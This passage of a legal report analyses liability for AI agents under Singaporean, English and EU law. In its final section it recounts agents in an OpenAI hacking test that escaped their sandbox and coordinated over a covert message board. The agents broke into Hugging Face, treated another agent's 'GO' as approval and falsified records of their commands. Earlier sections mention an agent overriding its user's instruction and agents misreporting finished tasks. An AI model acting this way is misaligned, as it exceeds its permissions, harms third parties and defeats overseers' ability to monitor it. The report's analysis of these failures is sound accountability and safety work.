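| Alice, user | Tell the agent to ask first; monitor its work | She was asleep, and constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of an assistant |
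| Z, cloud provider | Take industry-standard security measures; perhaps use tests that keep agents out | It may not have expected agents to use its service |

Z's other customers controlled only where they stored their documents, so the group saw them purely as claimants. If Z's security had been poor, a court could reduce Z's damages for contributory negligence, and its customers might be able to sue it. The hypothetical assumes, however, that Z's security met industry standards.

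The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She easily meets it, since she repeated her instruction with every task and had no reason to expect the agent to break into a server.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reaches a similar result by comparing AI agents with employees. An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job, including during a small detour, but not for those committed on a "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for private purposes. If an agent replaces the user's goal with its own, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

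Alice's agent broke into the server as a step towards booking the class, so it was not on a frolic under Yao's test. Yao treats an unauthorised step of this kind like a method chosen by an independent contractor. A client who asks only for a result is generally not liable for how the contractor achieves it.

Yao applies the same reasoning to a real incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a commitment of that size.

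The comparison with contractors is incomplete. A human contractor can pay for the damage, which makes it easier to excuse the client. An agent can't pay, so someone else has to. Yao chooses the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers. This choice is reasonable, but it needs its own justification.

Human approval matters most in the case against Y. Yao would require an agent to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it, and IMDA's group listed approval features among Y's reasonable measures. The agent needed only one decision, so approval fatigue was not the problem. Singapore's governance framework recommends refusing an action when the approver is unreachable, but this agent went ahead because Alice was absent.

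Y could have made its software open Alice's document only through her link and end the task if the link failed. Ending the task would, at worst, have meant a missed class. It would have been harder to write a rule that recognised every kind of hacking from clicks and keystrokes. If Y could have enforced the simpler limit but relied on the model to follow Alice's wording, a court would have good grounds for finding a breach.

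### Proving that a precaution would have worked

The claimants also have to show that the carelessness caused their losses, which helps Alice further. The agent mentioned her instruction in its reasoning and then overrode it, so better wording would probably have made no difference, assuming that the written reasoning reflects what drove the agent.

To succeed against Y, the claimants would have to show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented the break-in, which is difficult when an agent may act differently each time. The UK statement, as A&O Shearman summarises it, suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards.

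Suppose an expert repeats Alice's request 1,000 times. The agent breaks into the server in eight runs without an enforced limit and in one run with it. The limit prevents about seven out of eight break-ins, so it would probably have prevented this one. If break-ins fell only from eight to five, the limit would have prevented three out of eight, and the claim would fail even if Y had been careless to leave the limit out.

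English courts have sometimes accepted proof that a defendant materially increased the risk of harm, where ordinary proof was impossible. They have not yet done so outside personal injury cases.

A victim of identity theft who lost $5,000 could not afford such an experiment, which would also require access to the same model, Y's software and the logs. Some members of IMDA's group thought that even with full access, nobody can say definitively how much training data a model needs or how varied it must be, and that a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong. Others replied that courts already deal with difficult evidence and can divide blame among several parties. That may be true of a dispute between Y and Z, which can both hire experts, but it does little to help the person who lost $5,000.

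Ramakrishnan would let claimants take their case to a jury by showing a clear malfunction, without further evidence of carelessness. Yao would count missing logs against the company responsible for keeping them. Both proposals would help, although the break-in by itself doesn't show whether the model developer or Y was at fault.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that looks for dangerous behaviour may create evidence that a claimant later uses against it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before release as well as lawsuits afterwards.

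### Foreseeing a type of harm

Even a careless company pays only for foreseeable types of harm. As in the PocketOS case, though, it need not have foreseen how the harm would happen. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but could have foreseen financial losses from bad trades.

The outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. A judge could treat money lost by the firm or its clients through bad trades as the same type of harm as money stolen from strangers, or as a different type. The same difficulty arises in Alice's case.

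| Description of the harm | Could Y have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Financial loss | Yes, because the agent makes purchases |
| Strangers' losses from leaked personal data | Arguably; the agent handles personal data, but only Alice's |
| Losses from an agent breaking into a server to book a class | Probably not, but this describes how the harm happened, so Y did not need to foresee it |

Some members of the group argued that the unpredictability of agents is itself foreseeable, because everyone in the industry knows about it. On this view, a company that builds an agent and chooses how much freedom to give it accepts that risk. But this argument would make every loss foreseeable, so the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability. The group recognised that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless somebody defined the type of harm.

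A narrower version of the argument is stronger. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK statement, under which a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Whether acts are unforeseeable depends on what people knew about that kind of behaviour, and that knowledge changes over time.

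IMDA published its hypothetical in May 2026. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a security test. A company that releases a similar agent now would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a break-in.

### Terms that the victims never accepted

Y's terms of use state that the agent may take unexpected actions and that Alice remains responsible for them. Between the two of them, this may shift the loss to Alice, although Singapore law restricts some disclaimers.

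Z's customers never agreed to Y's terms, so those terms cannot take away any claim they have against Y. The same principle, called privity, means they ordinarily could not enforce any promise the model developer made to Y. Jake Moffatt would have faced the same limit. The customers do have contracts with Z, but Z took standard precautions and may have limited its liability.

IMDA notes that disclaimers can also affect whether a duty of care exists, or how far it extends. That makes sense for someone who read the warning and could act on it, but much less for Z's customers, who could not have avoided an agent they knew nothing about.

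Contracts may still determine who ultimately bears the loss. A&O Shearman describes application developers as the "squeezed middle", because they may owe money to people harmed by their products but be unable to recover it from the model developer. If Y compensated the victims and its supplier had excluded liability, Y would bear the whole loss, even if the fault lay mostly in the model.

### Paying without proof of fault

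Under strict liability, Z and its customers would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They would still have to show that the agent caused their losses, and perhaps that it was defective. Singapore's current product liability rules do not cover losses from AI, so strict liability would require new legislation or a development in the common law.

IMDA's group discussed two arrangements. In the first, a defined group of companies shares liability, and a victim can claim from any of them. The company that pays then recovers contributions from the others, based partly on how much control each had. In the second, the law names a company to pay first, based on its wealth or its closeness to the events, and that company then recovers money from others at fault.

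Suppose Z loses $200,000 and 60 of its customers lose $5,000 each, so that losses total $500,000. If the law makes Y responsible for compensating the victims, Y pays the full amount. If a court later finds the model developer 40 per cent responsible, Y recovers $200,000 from the developer and bears the remaining $300,000. But if Y has only $100,000, the victims are left $400,000 short. Under shared liability, they could claim the rest from the model developer.

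The group's description of Alice as a user also matters, because its example of companies that might share strict liability included the deployer. If the law treated her as a deployer, she could face a $500,000 claim over an attempt to book a class.

Some members looked for a precedent in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine. The rule from that case applies to landowners who bring something unnatural onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes. If it escapes and does damage, they are liable even if they were not negligent. These members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled such an escape. Others were wary of calling agents dangerous things.

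The comparison with a reservoir captures the idea that whoever introduces a risk should pay when it gets out of control. But unlike a reservoir, which is dangerous because of the water in it, an agent is dangerous largely because of what it can access. The same model would have been harmless to Z if it could only draft Alice's emails. Y also sent its agent out to use other people's websites, so it is odd to say the agent escaped.

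Opponents of strict liability worried that companies could face unlimited claims, because a leak from a server can harm people anywhere, while a reservoir floods only the land below it. They thought companies might leave the market if they could not estimate what they might owe. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability may lead developers to withhold useful capabilities, because it takes too little account of benefits that go to others.

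The other objection was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Users might supervise their agents less, and developers might see no point in safeguards if the law treated careful and careless companies alike. The deputy chief executive of GovTech argues in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* that the incentive to test properly would disappear.

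This objection overstates the problem for developers, because being careful can still save them money even though it is no defence under strict liability. If testing costs Y $300,000 and prevents four break-ins at $500,000 each, Y saves $1.7 million, although it must still pay for any break-in that occurs. The objection is stronger for users, and a law could deal with it by letting the company recover its losses from a user who had been reckless.

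The group also considered limiting strict liability. Each limit would have a different effect on Alice's case:

- **High-risk uses only:** booking a class would probably not count, so the victims would get nothing unless the law looked at the agent's powers as well as its task.
- **A cap on the total:** with a cap of $250,000, the victims would recover half of their losses on average.
- **A limit on how far the harm has spread:** if the law covered only those one step away from the agent, Z could claim but its customers could not.
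- **Consumer products only:** this would include Alice's assistant, but not the same agent doing the same damage for a business.

The limit based on distance seems the least fair, because it would exclude the people who are least able to sue or insure themselves.

### Dogs and their owners

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard start from a different legal model, the treatment of animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether an accountable person or company controls them. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) gives these examples:

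| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear owner** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| **No clear owner** | Fox: a coding agent that spread false rumours about a person who rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

In this analogy for AI agents, the owner is responsible for a Pomeranian or a pit bull, but pit bulls need stricter regulation. According to Harvard Magazine, the three want regulation that keeps wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, so that a website such as a bank's could turn away untagged agents.

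The proposal has a practical advantage over *Rylands v Fletcher* because nobody has to decide whether all agents are dangerous. Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. By that measure, Alice's assistant was no longer low-risk once she gave it her card details, even if its usual tasks were harmless.

But the proposal does not settle who should pay in Alice's case. A dog usually has one owner, who both keeps and controls it. Alice ran the agent, Y designed it, and another company trained the model, so each could be considered the owner. A tag naming Alice could even direct claims towards the person with the least control. The tag also would not have kept the agent out of Z's servers, because the agent did not use the normal entrance, though it might have helped Z trace the agent afterwards.

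Ownerless agents may also be rarer than the examples suggest. Yao describes what seems to be the fox incident and reports that the agent had an operator, who had set it up, given it broad freedom and not reviewed what it published.

Weinstock expects real wolves to appear when thousands of agents delegate work to one another and nobody can trace an action back to a person. He compares agents to stray dogs if they keep running after their owners have forgotten them. He suggests treating an untraceable agent somewhat like a corporation, with industry insurance pools or government funds to compensate victims.

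### When everyone was careful

IMDA's group left one version of Alice's case unresolved. In it, the model developer trained and tested its model properly, Y added sensible safeguards, Alice gave clear instructions and Z's security met industry standards, but the agent still found a way in. Nobody is liable in negligence because nobody was careless. As the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, the loss then stays with whoever suffered it, which in this case is Z and its customers.

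An essay in Noema criticises American law for a similar result when somebody misuses a model. A developer that has done all the standard testing is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. One reply is that releasing an agent despite knowing this can itself be careless. But a court might find the release reasonable because the agent was useful to millions of people and very rarely did harm. Z's customers would then still bear their losses.

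The group listed factors that might help decide such a case, including what the companies disclosed, how their contracts and insurance divided the risk, who benefited from the agent and whether people reasonably relied on it. None of these justifies leaving the loss with Z's customers, who received no warning, agreed to nothing and gained nothing from Alice's booking. The model developer and Y both earned money from the agent, and Alice used it.

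Y could also spread the cost over many tasks, which the victims can't do. If one task in ten million led to a $500,000 loss, Y could cover it by charging five cents more per task. But if the rate were one in 100,000, the extra charge would be $5, and few people would pay that to have an agent book a class. Nobody yet has the data to tell which rate is closer, so an insurer would struggle to set a premium. In the meantime, a compensation fund like the one Weinstock proposes for ownerless agents could pay the victims. Developers would pay into the fund, and their contributions would change as the number of claims became clear.

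## European Union law: duties for providers and deployers, and liability for defective software

The European Union has adopted a form of strict liability for defective software in its revised Product Liability Directive (2024), while Singapore's working group could only discuss strict liability. A separate EU law, the AI Act (2024), requires companies to take precautions against harm, including human oversight of some AI systems.

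The AI Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission considers that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also cover agents, but calls its thinking on them "only preliminary". In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, added "Agentic AI" to a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems.

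### Which agents are high-risk

Suppose a Dutch furniture maker receives 600 applications for a job and uses an agent to read the CVs, rank the applicants, book interviews and send rejections. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the agent's legal classification depends on this task, not its technology. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, so the agent is high-risk. The same software would carry very few duties if it only summarised meetings.

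Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it. Workday's argument that its customers keep control over hiring would therefore not be enough to take its tools outside the Act. Some systems on the list are exempt, but Hogan Lovells notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. A supplier also can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several agents. Freshfields reads the draft guidelines as assessing linked agents as a whole, except for separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work.

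Most of the agents in the earlier cases would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Nannini and colleagues classify coding agents, personal assistants and invoice-processing agents as generally subject only to the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act would not have required anyone to oversee PocketOS's agent, even though it could delete a company's entire customer database. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of such software, but Nannini and colleagues point out that it does not require an agent to be safe in normal operation.

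General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends partly on the use the supplier intends. If the supplier presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help a supplier whose advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

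### Who has which duties

In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. "Operator" is a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and other companies, so it does not refer specifically to the person who runs the agent.

| Role | Position under the AI Act | Duties for the screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model for the companies that build on it |
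| Agent developer | Provider of a high-risk system | Build in logging and the means of oversight; assess the agent before selling it |
| Deployer: the furniture maker | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the agent, keep logs, inform applicants |
| Approver: the recruiter who releases rejections | May be the person to whom the deployer assigns oversight | None of her own under these articles |
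| Operator: the employee who starts the run | No separate position | None of their own under these articles |

In the Commission's online text of the Act, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

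Article 26 requires the furniture maker, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend the agent if it presents a risk, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

Leiden University (2026) reports that the legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses what makes this oversight effective by looking at the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The furniture maker's recruiter might have the authority to reinstate any applicant and know that the agent tends to mark down career breaks. But if a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing all 600 applications would take her 30 hours. Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per decision, although a company that gave her one afternoon would struggle to argue that her oversight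 was effective.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Subject to some exceptions, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. The Act sets no such minimum for recruitment. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not record how people actually exercised oversight. The furniture maker's log might show that the agent sent 588 rejections, but not whether the recruiter had read any of them.

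### When the deployer becomes the provider

Suppose the furniture maker has no recruitment software and instead tells its general office agent to rank the applicants. If that agent was not already high-risk, the firm has changed its intended purpose and, under *Article 25*, becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk agent or substantially modifies one.

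The original supplier must normally help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing, and a supplier that refuses can be fined. But a supplier that has clearly specified that its agent must not be turned into a high-risk system does not have to help. If one employee connects such an agent to the recruitment inbox, a firm of twenty people could therefore take on a provider's duties with little information about the software.

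Suppliers have an incentive to include such an exclusion. The draft guidelines limit its value by taking into account everything the supplier publishes. This is sensible, because a company that advertises its agent for use in hiring should not be able to pass the provider's duties to a customer who uses it as advertised.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk agent to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model or tools, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement could help agent developers that would otherwise be responsible for a model they can't inspect, but it does not determine who pays for any harm.

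An agent can also change without anyone deciding to modify it. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Expected adaptation:** the agent chooses from a documented set of tools or looks up information. If the provider tested and documented this behaviour, it is not a substantial modification.
- **Continued learning:** the agent retrains on the recruiter's decisions. If the provider's assessment did not cover this, it may be a substantial modification.
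- **Unplanned drift:** the agent's stored memories gradually change how it ranks people, or it finds new ways to combine its tools. Nobody may notice when it moves outside what the provider assessed.

They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. They recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. The furniture maker, for example, could give the agent the same test applications every month and check whether the ranking has changed.

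### What applies now

When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the duties for high-risk recruitment systems were due to apply that August. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

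| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers; the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses, including recruitment |
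| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

Articles 12, 14, 25 and 26 are among the postponed provisions, so they do not yet bind the furniture maker or its supplier. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

Some agents will remain exempt after those dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private employer could still be using an exempt recruitment agent in 2031. Suppliers often replace an agent's underlying model, so it will matter a great deal whether doing so counts as a significant change.

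The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which can include job rejections. Nannini and colleagues also report that, according to guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, a company remains legally responsible for an agent it deploys even when the agent acts autonomously.

### Overseeing an agent that has already moved on

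Article 14 is easiest to apply to software that produces a ranking and waits for the recruiter to decide. An agent might instead rank 600 applicants, book 12 interviews and send 588 rejections in ten minutes. The recruiter could review its work that evening, but by then some of the rejected applicants may have accepted other jobs.

Nannini and colleagues argue that when an agent's actions are irreversible and leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing them afterwards is not enough, and the agent must allow someone to intervene in time, for example by asking for confirmation. But Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so prior approval is not always compulsory. Whether it is depends first on the provider's own risk assessment, and the provider may be marketing the agent on its speed.

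A stop button also has limits. If the recruiter stops the agent after 300 rejections, half the applicants will have received an answer, and some may have interviews booked that the firm no longer intends to hold. To stop in a safe state, the agent would need to record what it had finished and leave the remaining applications untouched.

The agent may also undermine its own supervision. Nannini and colleagues note that a model's training data contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and that further training may have rewarded evasion. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The recruiter's decisions therefore need to be backed by enforced rules, not just a prompt.

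They propose holding only the risky action and whatever depends on its result, so that people stay involved without stopping all the work. The software would trace these dependencies, let independent tasks continue, and recheck the dependent ones after a person had decided. For example, the agent could hold the 588 rejections for the recruiter while it booked interviews with the 12 highest-ranked applicants.

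This would make waiting less of a burden, and so reduce the temptation to remove the checkpoint. But tasks that do not use each other's results can still affect each other. If the recruiter finds that the agent wrongly rejected someone, all 12 interview places may already be taken. The software would have to treat the places as a shared resource and keep some free. The recruiter would still have 588 rejections to review, with the same risk of approval fatigue.

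Nannini and colleagues report Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", who is held responsible for failures she could not realistically have prevented. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but here the law requires a company to put somebody in that position. Fink also sees an inverse relationship between the intensity of oversight and other safeguards. For example, a company might spend less on testing how its agent treats career breaks because a recruiter is supposed to catch the mistakes.

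The Act's wording gives the recruiter some protection. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on companies, and Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. A provider therefore can't use her as a substitute for accurate and secure software. But the Act does not stop her employer from disciplining her or citing her approval in a dispute. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly criticises the Act for presuming overseers with "almost superhuman capacities".

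### Compensation for a defective agent

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. According to Inside Privacy, the directive extends to AI and other software. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

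Suppose a woman in Lyon asks her personal assistant agent to tidy her online storage, and it permanently deletes her family photographs. Recovering them from old devices costs her €3,000. The directive counts the destruction of data as damage if the data was not used for professional purposes. She could claim against several companies:

- the agent developer, as manufacturer of the product;
- the model developer, as manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective;
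- an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if the manufacturer is based elsewhere;
- a company that substantially modified the agent outside the original manufacturer's control.

Distributors and online marketplaces can also be liable in limited circumstances. A company that only deploys an agent is not liable under these rules, so claims against it depend on other laws.

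If the agent developer and the model developer are both liable, she can recover the full €3,000 from either, and the two companies divide the amount between them. The agent developer can't escape her claim through its terms of use. But a contract can prevent the agent developer from recovering its loss from a very small company that supplied a defective software component.

She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* highlights new access to evidence and presumptions that the defendant can rebut. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

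- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. This rule would have helped the victims in Singapore's test case, who could not have afforded expert tests. The developer in Lyon might still argue that she had asked for old files to be deleted, so the record of her request would matter as much as it does for an agent's payments.

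The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. If the report's main examples all fell under EU law, the directive would treat them as follows.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The family photographs | Yes | Destroyed personal data |
| PocketOS's customer bookings | No | A company's professional data |
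| The furniture maker's payment on a forged invoice | No | A company's financial loss |
| Money stolen from people whose data leaked in Alice's case | Probably not | Financial loss following a breach of privacy |
| A job lost because a screening agent discriminated | No | Discrimination and lost income |

If the rejected applicant developed a medically recognised psychological illness, she might have a claim, because the directive covers that kind of injury. But she would have to show that a defect in the agent caused it.

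Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that, after a correction, the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. A directive does not by itself give people rights against private companies, so someone harmed in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law or try to claim against the state.

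The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have given the rejected applicant more help. The Commission cited discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of the claims the directive would make easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

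Without that directive, her claim depends mainly on national law. EU equality law helps her against the employer. If she establishes facts that suggest it discriminated, it must prove that it did not. But she may not have those facts, and the law helps her less against the company that built the agent. From December 2027 the employer will have to tell her that it used a high-risk system, but it may be free to delete the logs after six months. Authorities will be able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 14, but she will receive none of that money.

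## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: when the developer is also deployer and operator

In July 2026, two months after IMDA published its hypothetical case about an agent that breaks into a server, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks and started the runs, and it was responsible for watching the agents, which no customer was using.

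### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a short text called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately.

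Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software, and began using the same server to leave each other messages.

Working at OpenAI's offices, two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' behaviour. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

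On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next three days the agents combined these credentials with previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtain some of its internal credentials and download four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

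The agents did less harm than their access allowed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety rules blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

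OpenAI revised its explanation as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone looking for the answers. A month later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) identified four causes: cheating to earn a better score, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals.

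The METR and Redwood investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the right flag but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

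### One company in every role

In the PocketOS case, each of the four companies could point to another's setting, warning or mistake. OpenAI is far less able to blame others for what its agents did at Hugging Face, because it was their developer, deployer and operator.

| Role | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic built the model, Cursor the agent | OpenAI |
| Deployer | PocketOS | OpenAI |
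| Approver | Unclear whether anyone approved the command | OpenAI staff who authorised the tests and let them continue |
| Operator | Whoever was running the agent | OpenAI staff who ran the tests |
| Harmed | PocketOS and its customers | Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests |

Only OpenAI chose to run thousands of hacking agents with reduced safeguards, but other parties also contributed to the break-in. JFrog's software on the internal server had flaws that nobody knew about. Hugging Face's own systems had flaws too, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a court could reduce its damages if its security had been poor, as in the case of Alice's assistant.

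An outsider can therefore easily tell which company should answer for the intrusion, but will find it harder to learn who inside OpenAI made the important decisions, because OpenAI holds almost all the evidence. When several companies share the roles, their contracts, support messages and public arguments leave some trace of who did what, as Crane's dispute with Railway did.

### The barrier around the agents

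OpenAI tried to contain the agents by blocking their access to the internet. This rule was enforced, unlike the freeze that Replit's agent ignored. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a server connected to the internet. The rule failed when the agents found flaws in that server and made it send requests for them.

In Amer and colleagues' proof, a perfect monitor must be able to stop every action. OpenAI's barrier depended on a server that could be used to breach it, and the agents it contained were good at finding software flaws. The company has since restricted outside connections at several independent points, so compromising one server should no longer be enough to get past the barrier.

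OpenAI had also left out controls that it uses with customers. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they had the prompt instructions and surrounding software that customers' agents get. At that rate, about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done so. This estimate is rough because the agents recruited one another and a single agent could share a stolen credential with the rest.

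Another missing control was a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI says the current version of this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test favours the monitor, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

The agents' attempt at an approval checkpoint shows why it matters who gives approval. One agent recognised that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had approved anything. A few agents refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of those active on the board at the height of the attack joined it.

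The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. The outside investigators found false commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record of the commands that ran. An investigator would need that record, because an audit trail that the agent can edit is of little use.

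### The people who could have stopped them

OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to intervene.

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July breach |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to agents that were probing the internal network during an ExploitGym run | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
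| 5 July | Responders found that the software server had been compromised at administrator level | They took it offline and repaired it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The decision on 27 June looks the worst in hindsight, because the on-call staff had worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They also had two weeks to act before the agents breached Hugging Face, whereas PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. But suspicious activity may have seemed normal in a test of hacking, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needed clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

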